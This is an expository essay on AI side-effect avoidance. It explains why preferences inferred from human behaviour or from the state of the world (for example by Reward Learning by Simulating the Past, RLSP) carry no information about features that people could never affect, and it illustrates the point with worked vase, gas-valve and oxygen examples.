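# Why human-derived evidence of fragility runs out as an agent's reach grows

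## Fragile and robust features, and where their labels come from

A side effect is a change an agent makes to its environment that its task does not call for. Researchers study side effects mostly in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to choose actions that maximize a numerical reward. Many side effects are harmless, and people welcome some of them. To avoid the harmful ones, an agent needs to know which parts of its surroundings it may alter. In one family of proposals, it learns this from the condition in which people keep a place, the way they act, or their answers to questions. This evidence is limited because people show care or carelessness only towards things they can affect, and a machine may be able to affect more than they can.

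The standard example is a vase. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase of water in its path. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) places a similar problem in a small simulated room. Alice, the robot's operator, tells it to go to a purple door but forgets to mention the vase, and the robot goes straight through the vase. The robot plans correctly for the reward it was given, but that reward includes a value for standing at the door and none for vases, so the robot will break the vase to save a single step.

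Alice could add a penalty for broken vases, but Amodei and colleagues point out that the robot might also short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such side effect. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) collected real examples in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*. In one, a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. Researchers have since extended the concern to language models that operate software tools, mostly when evaluating a finished agent, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026).

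### Features, and what the agent knows about them

Most of the formal models behind these examples are Markov decision processes. Such a model has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that assigns to every state an action, or a probability for each action. In a factored Markov decision process, each state is a combination of values of several variables, and these variables are the features.

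*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) uses a gridworld with doors, carpets, boxes and a switch that the robot has to turn off. The features include the robot's location, whether each door is open, whether the carpet is clean and where each box stands. An action usually changes few of them; toggling the switch leaves boxes, doors and carpets as they were. Factoring states into features is useful here because a person who wants to tell the robot what to leave alone would much rather go through ten yes-or-no features than the 1,024 states they make.

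All of this assumes that somebody has already chosen the features, because an agent can't label a variable that is missing from its description of the world. Shah and colleagues coded their features by hand, including one for the number of broken vases, and they acknowledge that this is unrealistic.

A side effect has to be a change that the agent's own actions caused. Measuring how far the world has moved from its starting state doesn't isolate these changes, because the world also changes by itself. Shah and colleagues put a toy train running round a track in the room and tested an agent that was penalized for any departure from the initial features. The agent immediately broke the train, because a broken train stays in place.

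A feature is fragile if the agent's actions could change it in ways people would mind. It is robust if nothing the agent does to it causes harm that people would mind, so the agent may act on it freely. A fragility label is the agent's classification of a feature as fragile or robust, together with the evidence for that classification.

An agent seldom starts with a full set of labels. Zhang and colleagues have theirs sort the features into three sets:

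- free features, which it knows it may change (its own location, and the switch, since the task implies both);
- locked features, which it knows it must never change;
- unknown features, about which it has had no word either way.

The user in their model has only two sets of features, free and locked. They assume that what the agent knows agrees with the user's view, so $\Phi^A_F \subseteq \Phi^U_F$ and $\Phi^A_L \subseteq \Phi^U_L$, where $A$ is the agent and $U$ is the user. "Unknown" therefore describes only the agent's information, and the user has a settled view on every feature. Until the agent learns that view, it plans as though unknown features were locked. The assumption that the user has a settled view is plausible for carpets and boxes, but much less plausible for something the user has never been in a position to touch.

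### Delicate state

The distinction between fragile and robust features is easy to confuse with a similar one in Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022). *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* splits the state of a factored Markov decision process into a robust part $s$ and a "delicate" part $z$. State is delicate when it is both subtle and manipulable.

Subtle means that a reward for $z$ is hard to specify, and they give five ways this can happen. There may be no defensible ranking of the possible values of $z$, as with a user's political views. There may be a ranking that the designers cannot be trusted to write down. The reward may be unenforceable because $z$ is the machinery that computes the reward, so an agent that altered it would escape the penalty. The law may forbid the reward, as it might if $z$ were the market price of an asset. Or the designers may want to keep $z$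 outside the agent's role, much as judges apply the law without regard to the political consequences.

A state is manipulable if deliberate action on it can easily do harm. The definition of "deliberate" uses the instrumental control incentive from *Agent Incentives* (2021), which can arise only where a causal path runs from the agent's decision through the variable to its reward. An agent that has such an incentive over a variable and influences it counts as doing so deliberately.

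A state is stable if an agent is unlikely to harm it through unmotivated action, that is, by accident while doing something else. The definition of delicate does not include stability, but stability matters to what Farquhar and colleagues propose. They want to train agents that have no incentive to use delicate state as a means to an end, which makes people safer only if accidents do little damage. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens at once when pressed in the right places but stays shut when someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet.

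They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable in this sense, but users' preferences were not stable in their simulation of a content recommender. The simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, so even a recommender that picked articles at random shifted their tastes somewhat. An example can show that a system is unstable, but showing that a system is stable looks hard, and they describe stability as a matter of degree. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) attributes the stability condition to an assumption that accidental side effects are generally less harmful than direct influence. Its own definition of influence incentives includes accidental effects.

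A penalty for breaking the vase is easy to write once somebody has thought of it, so the vase is not subtle. It isn't stable either, since a clumsy robot will break it without trying to. The definitions of Farquhar and colleagues therefore put the vase in the robust part of the state, although it is clearly fragile. Fragility is a broader notion because it covers accidental as well as deliberate harm and does not depend on whether a reward would be hard to write. A person's political beliefs are fragile too, but people may mind the influence itself more than any particular belief that results from it.

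The split also requires someone, or something, to supply the labels. Farquhar and colleagues take the division into $s$ and $z$ as an input and describe making it as a complicated ethical decision.

### Two questions in one label

A fragility label depends on whether the agent's actions can change the feature and, separately, on whether people would mind if they did. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) draws a similar distinction with the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. She can influence attendance and, through it, test results. She would also benefit if fewer students fell ill, but her decision has no effect on illness. In the paper's analysis, she therefore has an incentive to control attendance but not illness. The example considers the decision-maker's own wishes, whereas a fragility label concerns the wishes of the people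 affected.

A feature can therefore be robust either because nobody minds what happens to it or because people would mind very much but the agent can't affect it. The sun, for example, is robust with respect to a robot vacuum cleaner for the second reason. The label "robust" doesn't show which reason applies, and the difference matters as soon as the agent becomes more capable. If the robot is given an arm, everything that was safe only because the robot had no arm needs a new label.

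What people mind can also change with what an agent is able to do. Zhang and colleagues mention a user who is content for interior doors to stay open as long as the exterior doors are closed, and elsewhere they mention a cat that might get out. If we combine the two examples, a robot that cannot open the front door can safely leave the kitchen door open, but once it can open the front door, leaving the kitchen door open may let the cat escape. The user's values are the same, but the label was correct only for the earlier situation. Scale has a similar effect. Saisubramanian and colleagues observe that a design decision that looked innocuous in testing may have a significant impact once the system is in wide use. Stability also depends on who or what is handling the object. A puzzle box that survives use as a mallet in a human hand might break in a hydraulic one.

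### Three kinds of human evidence

An agent can often observe what it has changed, but it cannot directly observe whether anyone minds. In an example from Saisubramanian and colleagues, a robot may detect that it scratched a wall without knowing that the scratch is unwelcome. It has to learn that from people, which it can do in three main ways.

An agent can learn what people care about from the state they have left behind. Suppose Alice has been walking around a room for a while before a robot arrives, and a vase in the room is still whole. Relatively few ways of moving around the room would leave the vase whole, so a robot using Shah and colleagues' method infers that she cares about keeping vases intact. The robot learns little about her view of the carpet, which would look the same whatever she thought of it.

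An agent can gather evidence about which features are fragile by watching people act. Inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone wants from how they behave, and *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies it to things people avoid. Sixteen volunteers walked to a fixed goal across a floor with an obstacle on it. The method already had a reward fitted to walks over the same floor without the obstacle, and it looked for one-foot squares that the volunteers avoided more than this reward could explain. It correctly predicted an obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the obstacle's squares and marked three others by mistake.

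An agent can also ask the user which features it may change. In the gridworld of Zhang and colleagues, the robot's quickest route to the switch crosses a carpet, which would get dirty, and the robot doesn't know whether that is allowed. Other routes involve opening a door or moving a box, and the boxes may hold fragile things that only the user knows about. The robot asks about a few of these features, and each answer moves one out of the unknown set. Questions are more direct than the other two sources, but they use up the user's patience, which is why Zhang and colleagues rule out asking about everything.

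### Reach

An actor's reach is the set of features whose course it can alter by some choice of the actions open to it. Write $\Pi$ for the set of policies the actor could follow, and $P_\pi(\phi)$ for the probabilities of the various courses feature $\phi$ might take if it follows policy $\pi$ while everyone else behaves as before. Then

$$R(\Pi) = \{\phi : P_\pi(\phi) \neq P_{\pi'}(\phi) \text{ for some } \pi, \pi' \in \Pi\}.$$

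The definition is the same for a person and a machine; only $\Pi$ differs, so two actors in the same house can have different reaches. In the causal diagrams of Carey and colleagues, a variable is out of reach if no chain of arrows leads to it from the decision, and *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) states that this rules out accidental effects as well as intended ones. The formal models classify each variable as either in reach or out of reach. In practice, an actor can affect many things only very slightly, so applying the idea requires a threshold.

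Research on speeding up reinforcement learning has also studied what lies outside an agent's reach. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, call a part of the state exogenous when its next value does not depend on what the agent does. In their example, a controller adjusts the settings of a mobile phone network but does not affect the number of customers, their locations or the weather, all of which make its reward noisy. (A controller bad enough to drive customers to a rival would break this assumption, so what counts as exogenous depends on what the agent can do.) They give algorithms that find exogenous variables in logged data, so that this noise can be removed and the agent can learn faster. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (2022) makes the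 split factor by factor, which comes very close to reach as defined above, and its learner does not know in advance which factors are exogenous. An agent might therefore map much of its own reach without human help, but it could not learn from the logs what people would mind.

Dietterich and colleagues also prove that if the reward is the sum of two parts, one depending only on exogenous variables and the other covering the rest, then any policy that is best for the second part is best overall. An actor's preferences about things it cannot influence, however strong, therefore make no difference to what it should do.

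Evidence can also be missing for objects within a person's reach. In one of Shah and colleagues' rooms, the vase stands far from any sensible route between Alice's starting point and her goal. She could have walked over and broken it, but she had no reason to go there. Given her starting point, the method assigns broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot, whose goal lies past the vase, breaks it.

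Let $R_H$ be the reach of the people who supply the evidence and $R_A$ the reach of the agent that uses it. What people do, and the state they leave things in, can provide evidence about features in $R_H$, but the agent needs labels for everything in $R_A$. If $R_A$ lies inside $R_H$, the difficulties are the ordinary ones of sparse and noisy data. Otherwise, $R_A \setminus R_H$ contains features that the agent can change and the people never could. The agent can still ask about these, but the person answering has no experience of handling them. Suppose Alice's house has a gas valve behind a sealed panel that she cannot open but her new robot can. The valve has stayed in one position for thirty years, but it would have stayed there whether she dreaded anyone turning it or had never thought about it.

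## Why human behaviour says nothing about what humans could not change

A robot can't learn what Alice wants from the position of her gas valve, even with more data of the same kind. A few lines of algebra show why, and they are easiest to follow in Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), Shah and colleagues' method for inferring preferences from the state of a room.

### How RLSP works

*Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) first describes a version of the method that would be far too slow to run. It simulates what Alice would do under every reward function she might have, and keeps the reward functions that could have produced the room as the robot finds it. An intact vase rules out many of them, but dust on the vase rules out hardly any, because the vase would gather dust under nearly all of them.

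RLSP does this with a formula instead of a list. It assumes Alice's reward is a weighted sum, $r(s;\theta)=\theta^{\top}f(s)$, where $f(s)$ holds the values of the features in state $s$ and $\theta$ holds the weights, which set how much each feature counts for or against the state. If Alice dislikes broken vases, the weight on the number of broken vases is negative. The robot has to find $\theta$. It already knows how the room responds to every action, because otherwise it could not tell whether Alice made something the way it is or it got that way by itself.

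Alice doesn't always act for the best. In the Boltzmann model, which RLSP borrows from earlier work on inverse reinforcement learning, she picks better actions more often, with probability

$$\pi_t(a\mid s,\theta)=\exp\big(Q_t(s,a;\theta)-V_t(s;\theta)\big).$$

$Q_t(s,a;\theta)$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and carrying on in the same manner afterwards:

$$Q_t(s,a;\theta)=\theta^{\top}f(s)+\sum_{s'}\mathcal T(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s';\theta),$$

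where $\mathcal T(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$. The term $V_t(s;\theta)=\ln\sum_a\exp Q_t(s,a;\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. When two actions are about equally good, Alice chooses almost at random. When one is much better, she nearly always takes it.

The robot sees none of these choices. It sees one state, $s_0$, after Alice has been acting for $T$ steps from some earlier state $s_{-T}$. To get the probability of what it sees, it adds up every past that could have led there:

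$$p(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{\text{pasts}}p(s_{-T})\prod_{t=-T}^{-1}\pi_t(a_t\mid s_t,\theta)\,\mathcal T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

RLSP then adjusts $\theta$ in whatever direction makes $s_0$ more probable. That direction, the gradient of $\ln p(s_0\mid\theta)$, is an average over the possible pasts, each weighted by how probable it is given $s_0$ and the current $\theta$. Each past contributes

$$\sum_{t=-T}^{-1}\Big(f(s_t)+\mathbb E\big[\mathcal F_{t+1}(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t\big]-\mathcal F_t(s_t)\Big),$$

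where $\mathcal F_t(s)$ is the total of each feature that Alice would accumulate on average from $s$ onwards. Every bracket compares what follows from the action she took with what follows, on average, from the actions she might have taken. If the action led to fewer broken vases than her average, the bracket pushes the weight on broken vases down.

RLSP starts from a Gaussian prior centred on zero, so a reward weight stays at zero unless the evidence moves it. After estimating the reward, the robot adds a multiple of the reward for its own task and plans to maximise the sum.

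### A vase and a valve in numbers

Suppose Alice can cross the room by a short path that breaks a vase, which costs her a penalty $w$, or by a longer path that costs her 1 in time. Under the Boltzmann model, the vase stays whole with probability

$$\frac{e^{-1}}{e^{-1}+e^{-w}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{1-w}}.$$

If she doesn't care about the vase ($w=0$), the probability that it stays intact is 0.27. If she cares a lot ($w=5$), it is 0.98. An intact vase favours $w=5$ over $w=0$ by about 3.65 to 1. If she has crossed the room five times without breaking it, and we treat the crossings as independent choices, the odds grow to about 650 to 1. The evidence is much better at showing that she cares than how much she cares, because an intact vase is almost as likely under $w=5$ as under $w=50$.

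Now give Alice a second wish. She attaches a value $v$ to the gas valve staying as it is, but she can't open the panel, so the valve stays as it is on either path and $v$ goes to both:

$$\frac{e^{v-1}}{e^{v-1}+e^{v-w}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{1-w}}.$$

The $v$ has dropped out, so comparing any two of its values gives a ratio of 1 after any number of crossings.

### The general argument

The same thing happens in any environment that meets RLSP's assumptions. Let feature $i$ be out of Alice's reach, and let $G_t(s)$ be the total of that feature, on average, from state $s$ at time $t$ to the end. Nothing she does alters the feature's course, so for every action $a$

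$$G_t(s)=f_i(s)+\sum_{s'}\mathcal T(s'\mid s,a)\,G_{t+1}(s').$$

Write $\tilde Q$ and $\tilde V$ for what $Q$ and $V$ would be if $\theta_i$ were zero, and work backwards from the last step. If $V_{t+1}=\theta_iG_{t+1}+\tilde V_{t+1}$, then

$$Q_t(s,a)=\theta_iG_t(s)+\tilde Q_t(s,a),$$

$$V_t(s)=\ln\sum_a\exp\big(\theta_iG_t(s)+\tilde Q_t(s,a)\big)=\theta_iG_t(s)+\tilde V_t(s).$$

The weight adds the same amount to the value of every action. Alice's policy depends on $Q_t-V_t$, which equals $\tilde Q_t-\tilde V_t$, and $\theta_i$ has vanished from it. The likelihood of $s_0$ contains $\theta$ only through the policy, so it is flat in $\theta_i$:

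$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_i}\ln p(s_0\mid\theta)=0.$$

The gradient formula gives the same answer directly. For a feature out of Alice's reach, the action she took has the same consequences as her average action, so every bracket is zero in every possible past.

By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the likelihood times the prior. If the prior treats $\theta_i$ as independent of the other weights, the posterior for $\theta_i$ is simply the prior. (A prior that tied the weight of the valve to the weight of the stove would pass on whatever the robot learned about the stove. It would do so because somebody assumed that valves are like stoves, and Alice's behaviour could not test that assumption.)

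Dietterich and colleagues use the same cancellation to remove noise from an agent's reward. But if someone is trying to work out what Alice wants, the cancellation removes the information they are looking for. She may care a great deal about something that none of her choices affect, just as people can value the mere existence of a distant species, which economists call existence value.

Watching Alice directly doesn't reveal $\theta_i$ either, because the likelihood of a full demonstration is a product of the same action probabilities, and none of them depends on $\theta_i$. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states more generally that if two reward functions produce the same policy and the same distribution of trajectories, no estimator that uses only the demonstrations can distinguish them.

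RLSP still gives the valve a weight of zero, because it reports the most probable weights and the prior peaks at zero. Zero is also the right weight for something Alice doesn't mind. The full posterior would distinguish these cases, because for the valve it would be as wide as the prior. Shah and colleagues describe a version that samples from the full posterior, and they suggest using it to find uncertain features and ask Alice about them. In early trials it was slower and noisier than RLSP, and they averaged its samples into a single estimate, which discards the width.

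### When the weight does not cancel

The same result holds for any rule that, like the Boltzmann model, depends only on differences in value between actions, including the rule of always choosing the best action. It would not hold if probabilities were proportional to the values themselves, because adding 10 to two actions worth 2 and 1 would change the odds from 2:1 to 12:11. But it would be odd if people chose more randomly between two corridors because they valued the atmosphere highly.

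The proof also assumes that Alice acts for a fixed number of steps whatever she does. If she could leave for good, she would collect more of the feature by staying, so her decision to leave would be evidence of how she values it. For example, people who can't stop the aircraft can still move away from the airport. One could equally say that they can't change the aircraft but can change the noise in their bedroom, so the result depends a good deal on how one defines the features.

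Additivity is the assumption most likely to fail. Alice can't stop the rain, but she can close the windows when it starts. If her reward contains a term for rain and open windows together, $\theta_{ij}f_if_j$, then closing the windows is evidence about $\theta_{ij}$. It shows that she minds a wet floor, but not whether she likes rain itself, because that part of her reward cancels as before. Dietterich and colleagues' result also allows for such terms, since it removes only the part of the reward that depends solely on exogenous variables.

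Even this partial evidence requires the feature to vary by itself. Rain comes and goes, so a robot can compare what Alice does with the windows in each case. The valve has had the same value, $c$, for thirty years. An interaction between the valve and the stove is then $c\,\theta_{ij}f_j$, and her behaviour can reveal at most the sum $\theta_j+c\,\theta_{ij}$, which is how much she cares about the stove with the valve where it is. A robot that turns the valve changes $c$, so it needs to know the two weights separately.

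This also assumes that the robot correctly understands what Alice could do. If it wrongly believed she could open the panel, it would treat the fact that she hadn't touched the valve in thirty years as strong evidence about her wishes.

### What RLSP did in the test rooms

Shah and colleagues compared RLSP in small gridworlds with three other robots: one that followed only its task reward, one that also avoided any departure from the initial features, and one that used relative reachability. Relative reachability penalizes an action for making states harder to reach than they would have been if the robot had done nothing. They gave RLSP Alice's starting state in these tests.

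| Environment | Task reward alone | Penalty for any departure | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with vase | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apple collection | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Batteries, easy version | succeeds | only if the penalty is small | only if the penalty is small | succeeds |
| Batteries, hard version | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
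| Far-away vase | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

The apple room shows how much a single state can reveal. The robot has no task reward, but it finds two apples in a basket that was empty when Alice started, infers that she wants apples in baskets, and goes to pick more. In the battery rooms, a toy train stops unless somebody puts in a fresh battery. The robot sees that one of the two batteries is gone and the train is running. RLSP infers both that Alice wants the train to run and that she dislikes batteries, because either preference would have led to nearly the same room. The second inference is spurious, but it did no harm here because the robot used the remaining battery on the train. So evidence can fail to separate the weights of two features even when the human can change both.

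In the toy train example, RLSP put no weight on the train being at any particular point on its track, even though the train moves constantly. Shah and colleagues rightly count this as a success. But Alice could hardly influence the train's position except by breaking it, so this is close to the flat case. The estimate was right because nobody in the example cares where the train is, but RLSP would have given much the same estimate if somebody did.

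### Could not, or had no occasion to

The far-away vase in the last row of the table lies off Alice's route. Shah and Krasheninnikov explain that the pasts in which she breaks it are all very long, so they contribute little to the likelihood, and RLSP gives broken vases a weight near zero.

The case of the far-away vase looks like that of the valve, and the estimated weight is about the same, but Alice can reach the vase. Suppose the nearest route through the vase is worse for Alice by 6 than her usual one. The vase then stays whole with probability $1/(1+e^{-6-w})$, which is 0.9975 if she doesn't care about it and 0.99998 if $w=5$. One observation therefore favours caring by a factor of about 1.0025. Enough such observations would match the evidence from a single observation of the vase in the first example, but it would take more than 500.

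The intact far-away vase is also evidence that Alice didn't badly want it broken. If she had, say with $w=-10$, she would probably have made the detour, and the chance of finding the vase whole would be only 0.018. The intact vase therefore favours indifference over a strong wish to break it by about 55 to 1. An untouched valve doesn't provide even this evidence, because Alice couldn't have turned it however much she wanted it turned.

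The robot did avoid the far-away vase when Shah and colleagues stopped telling it where Alice had started and gave it a uniform prior over all starting states. Some of the pasts it considered begin at the purple door, and from there Alice's shortest path to her goal runs through the vase. In those pasts she must have gone round it, so the robot gives the vase a negative weight.

The result was worse in the ordinary room with the vase, where the penalty for breaking the vase shrank because the robot now also considered pasts in which Alice never came near it. But a mistaken preference for carpets disappeared. RLSP had inferred it because the few pasts consistent with a known start usually cross a carpet. Shah and colleagues call this improvement from knowing less counterintuitive and attribute it to the greater variety of pasts.

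The robot's success with the far-away vase deserves some suspicion, though. If Alice in fact started in the far corner, she never faced the choice that the robot assumes she made. She would have left the room exactly the same had she been indifferent to vases, and the robot would have drawn the same conclusion. Its caution would then rest on a false assumption. That mistake does little harm with vases, but the robot's success doesn't make the evidence any stronger.

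For a feature out of reach, uncertainty about the start doesn't produce even this. The likelihood under uncertainty is an average over starting states,

$$p(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{s_{-T}}p(s_{-T})\,p(s_0\mid s_{-T},\theta),$$

and if Alice can't reach the valve from any of them, every term is flat in the valve's weight. An average of flat terms is flat, whatever probabilities the prior gives them. The only way to get a slope is to include a past in which the panel was open, and if the panel has always had its seal, that past is impossible and not merely unlikely.

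Observing the results of a longer period of human activity doesn't help either. When Shah and colleagues had RLSP assume that Alice had been acting for longer than she really had, it still inferred correctly what the robot should not do, since a vase that has survived for longer is better evidence of care. It got worse at inferring tasks, because two apples in a hundred steps suggest that she has little interest in apples. But humans could not have changed the valve, so its state is no better evidence of care after a hundred steps than after one.

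### The deep-learning version

Adding up every possible past is feasible only in very small worlds. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaces the sum with samples. Its algorithm, Deep RLSP, trains one model to predict which action led to the present state and another to predict the state before that action. It alternates between them to build a trajectory backwards from $s_0$. It then simulates forwards from the point it has reached, using the policy for its current estimate of the reward, and compares the features along the two trajectories. The reward weights move towards the features of the inferred past and away from those of the forward simulation. Deep RLSP also learns its features, by training a neural network to compress and reconstruct states, whereas the original algorithm needed features written by hand.

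They tested Deep RLSP on simulated bodies that run and hop. It learned to balance, if somewhat erratically, from a single snapshot of a two-legged "cheetah" balancing on its front leg. From one snapshot of the cheetah running forwards, it reached an average return of 4,591, compared with 13,236 for a policy trained on the true reward. Simply rewarding similarity to the snapshot scored higher on running, at 6,466, but failed to reproduce the balancing. In the gridworlds, with the original hand-written features, Deep RLSP succeeded wherever exact RLSP had.

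In *Learning what to do by simulating the past*, Lindner and colleagues (2021) write that an agent has to distinguish what the user "couldn't control" from what the user "deliberately designed". They give the example of a visitor who walks into a room, finds an elaborate house of cards, and knows at once not to knock it down because someone must have built it. Simulating the past lets an agent make that inference about the cards without also concluding that somebody arranged the weather. But the agent still doesn't know how much people care about the weather, and the limitations that Lindner and colleagues discuss, such as poor inverse models and several people sharing one environment, do not include this one.

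One of their simplifications could even make matters slightly worse. The exact gradient contains a correction for luck, which discounts a state that Alice reached by chance. Lindner and colleagues drop it because it takes a lot of computation and averages out to zero. When a feature varies at random and Alice can't affect it, the correction makes the gradient for that feature exactly zero for each single observation. Without it, a robot that arrived on a sunny day would shift its estimate a little towards Alice liking sun. These shifts would cancel over many independent observations, but the method's appeal is that it can learn from one.

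### More people and more environments

Observing other people in other houses might reveal what Alice's behaviour can't. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this for people who share a reward function but act in different environments. It often works. They give a condition on the environments, checked by computing the rank of a matrix, under which observing two such people is enough to determine the reward up to a constant.

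Rolland and colleagues also prove that the reward cannot be identified, from any number of experts, if the state contains a variable whose next value depends only on its own previous value. The variable may behave differently in each environment and may affect everything else there, but adding any function of it to the reward still does not change any expert's behaviour. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of chosen features makes identification easier in general, but it does not help if one of those features depends on this variable alone, because their rank condition for such rewards then fails too.

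*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same gap more precisely. It shows that, for a fixed start distribution and fixed dynamics, behaviour leaves the reward undetermined in two ways. The first is potential shaping, which adds some amount to the reward in one state and subtracts it, on average, in the next. The equation for $G_t$ above has this form, so a reward for any feature out of reach amounts to potential shaping, and no behaviour can confirm or refute it. The second is that the reward could be anything in situations that have probability zero under the demonstrator's policy. In Alice's house, "valve turned" is such a situation, but "far-away vase broken" is not, because a Boltzmann chooser gives every available action a nonzero probability.

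*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) ties what a learner can identify to the feature differences that feasible trajectories can produce. If no two trajectories in the house differ in what happens to the valve, its weight in the reward stays ambiguous even with unlimited, idealized feedback. The paper proposes teaching in several environments. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and has the learner choose the dynamics for the expert's next demonstration.

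Both approaches create new evidence by changing what the demonstrator can do, rather than getting more out of the old evidence. This solves the problem where such changes are possible. For example, somebody could unseal the panel and see how Alice treats the valve. The active method suits cases where rearranging the environment takes little effort compared with collecting demonstrations, which may include households. But nobody will rearrange the climate or the inside of a working reactor just to see how people behave.

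### The oxygen example

Shah and colleagues described a version of this problem in 2019. We prefer that the atmosphere contain oxygen, they write, but it does so "in spite of human action", so RLSP would not infer the preference, though few are stronger or more widely shared. Nobody had to work to put the oxygen there, so the air, unlike the house of cards, shows no trace of human effort.

The phrase "in spite of" suggests that human behaviour can be misleading, as well as uninformative, about what people could not change. People burn fuel, which uses up oxygen, but each person's effect is minute and nobody lights a stove to reduce the oxygen in the air. A method that assumed people could choose how much oxygen the atmosphere contains could still treat the burning as evidence that they would prefer less.

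*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) draws a more hopeful point from the oxygen example. Nobody chose the oxygen level, but humans evolved on Earth, so their needs match its conditions. The state of the world can therefore carry information about human preferences even where no human has shaped it. In RLSP's terms, this breaks the assumption that the starting state $s_{-T}$ is independent of $\theta$. The paper uses this connection to define how bad an outcome is, by comparing an agent's performance with that of a trajectory unrelated to anyone's preferences.

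A robot could in principle build the same connection into its prior and start by assuming that people want the air roughly as it is. That seems reasonable for oxygen, because evolution had a very long time to adapt people to their surroundings. The assumption is much weaker for a valve that has been behind a panel for thirty years, and it doesn't indicate how much a change would matter.

Shah and colleagues thought the limitation would matter little for household robots but might become important for more capable systems. A robot vacuum cleaner that gives oxygen a weight of zero is harmless because the atmosphere is out of its reach too.

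## How missing evidence leads to damage as an agent's reach grows

A weight of zero on oxygen in a machine's reward becomes dangerous once the machine can use oxygen up and gains something by doing so. Both might be true of a system that ran much of the world's industry, even if its designers had inferred its reward from the same evidence as a robot vacuum cleaner's. The evidence doesn't get worse as the machine becomes more capable, but the machine starts to act on parts of its reward that nobody could check.

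### Zero as permission

With RLSP, the harm happens when the robot plans. Suppose Alice's robot has an arm that can open the sealed panel, and turning the gas valve would let the robot reach its goal one step sooner. The inferred weight of the valve is zero, so the valve doesn't affect either plan's score, and the robot chooses the quicker plan.

Shah and colleagues tuned $\lambda$, the multiplier on the robot's task reward. Lowering $\lambda$ can protect a vase that has a negative weight, but it can't protect the valve, which has a weight of zero, because saving a step is worth more than zero for any positive $\lambda$.

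The full posterior would at least record that the weight of the valve is uncertain, but a robot that maximizes expected reward makes no use of this. If $F$ holds the feature totals that a plan would produce, then

$$\mathbb E[\theta^{\top}F]=\mathbb E[\theta]^{\top}F.$$

Only the average weight affects the plan. Suppose turning the valve saves the robot something worth 1, and the robot's belief about how much Alice would value having it turned is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The expected gain is 1, so the robot turns the valve. Yet by its own beliefs, turning the valve has a 42% chance of being worse than leaving it alone, and in those cases the average net loss is more than three times what the robot saved.

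Using a prior centred on zero means assuming that Alice is as likely to welcome a change to the valve as to object to it, so the prior is less neutral than it looks. That assumption is doubtful in a house where the gas supply works, because most ways of interfering with a working system make it worse. The robot could know this without knowing anything about Alice.

### Mistakes about what people could have done

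A robot may also give the valve a weight that is wrong and far from zero if it misjudges Alice's choice set, the options she had. The Boltzmann model compares what she did with everything the robot thinks she could have done, so an error in the choice set causes an error about her wishes.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger packet nearby. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. An option that someone overlooks is outside their choice set, just as it would be if they couldn't reach it.

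The same kind of mistake about Alice's sealed panel can push the robot's estimate in either direction. Suppose a pipe behind the panel gets rustier every winter, and the robot believes Alice could open the panel and treat the pipe at a cost of 1. If another winter's rust bothers her by an amount $w$, the model gives the probability that she leaves the pipe alone as

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{w-1}}.$$

This probability is 0.73 if she doesn't care ($w=0$) and 0.018 if she cares a lot ($w=5$), so an untreated pipe favours indifference by about 41 to 1. After three winters, treated as independent choices, the ratio is about 67,000 to 1. But she could not open the panel, so she would have left the pipe untreated either way, and the correct ratio is 1. Each winter makes the robot more confident that she doesn't care, without giving it any evidence of that.

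If the robot believes Alice could have turned the valve and saved 1 on heating, but didn't, it will infer that she wants the valve left alone, with the same odds of 3.65 to 1 per occasion as for the vase she walked around. A robot that overestimates people's powers will therefore infer that they don't care about a feature that deteriorates unless somebody protects it, and that they do care about one that stays as it is unless somebody interferes. The second mistake is usually safer, but not if Alice has spent years wishing she could shut off a slow leak, because the robot will conclude that she wants the leak.

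Freedman and colleagues classify such errors by how the human's real choice set, $C_H$, compares with the set the robot assumes, $C_R$, and by whether the best option in the two sets combined was open to the human. They leave out cases where the human does something the robot thought impossible, because the robot would notice its error and could fall back on some safe policy. Alice's robot gets no such warning because it assumes she has more options than she does, so nothing she does will look impossible to it.

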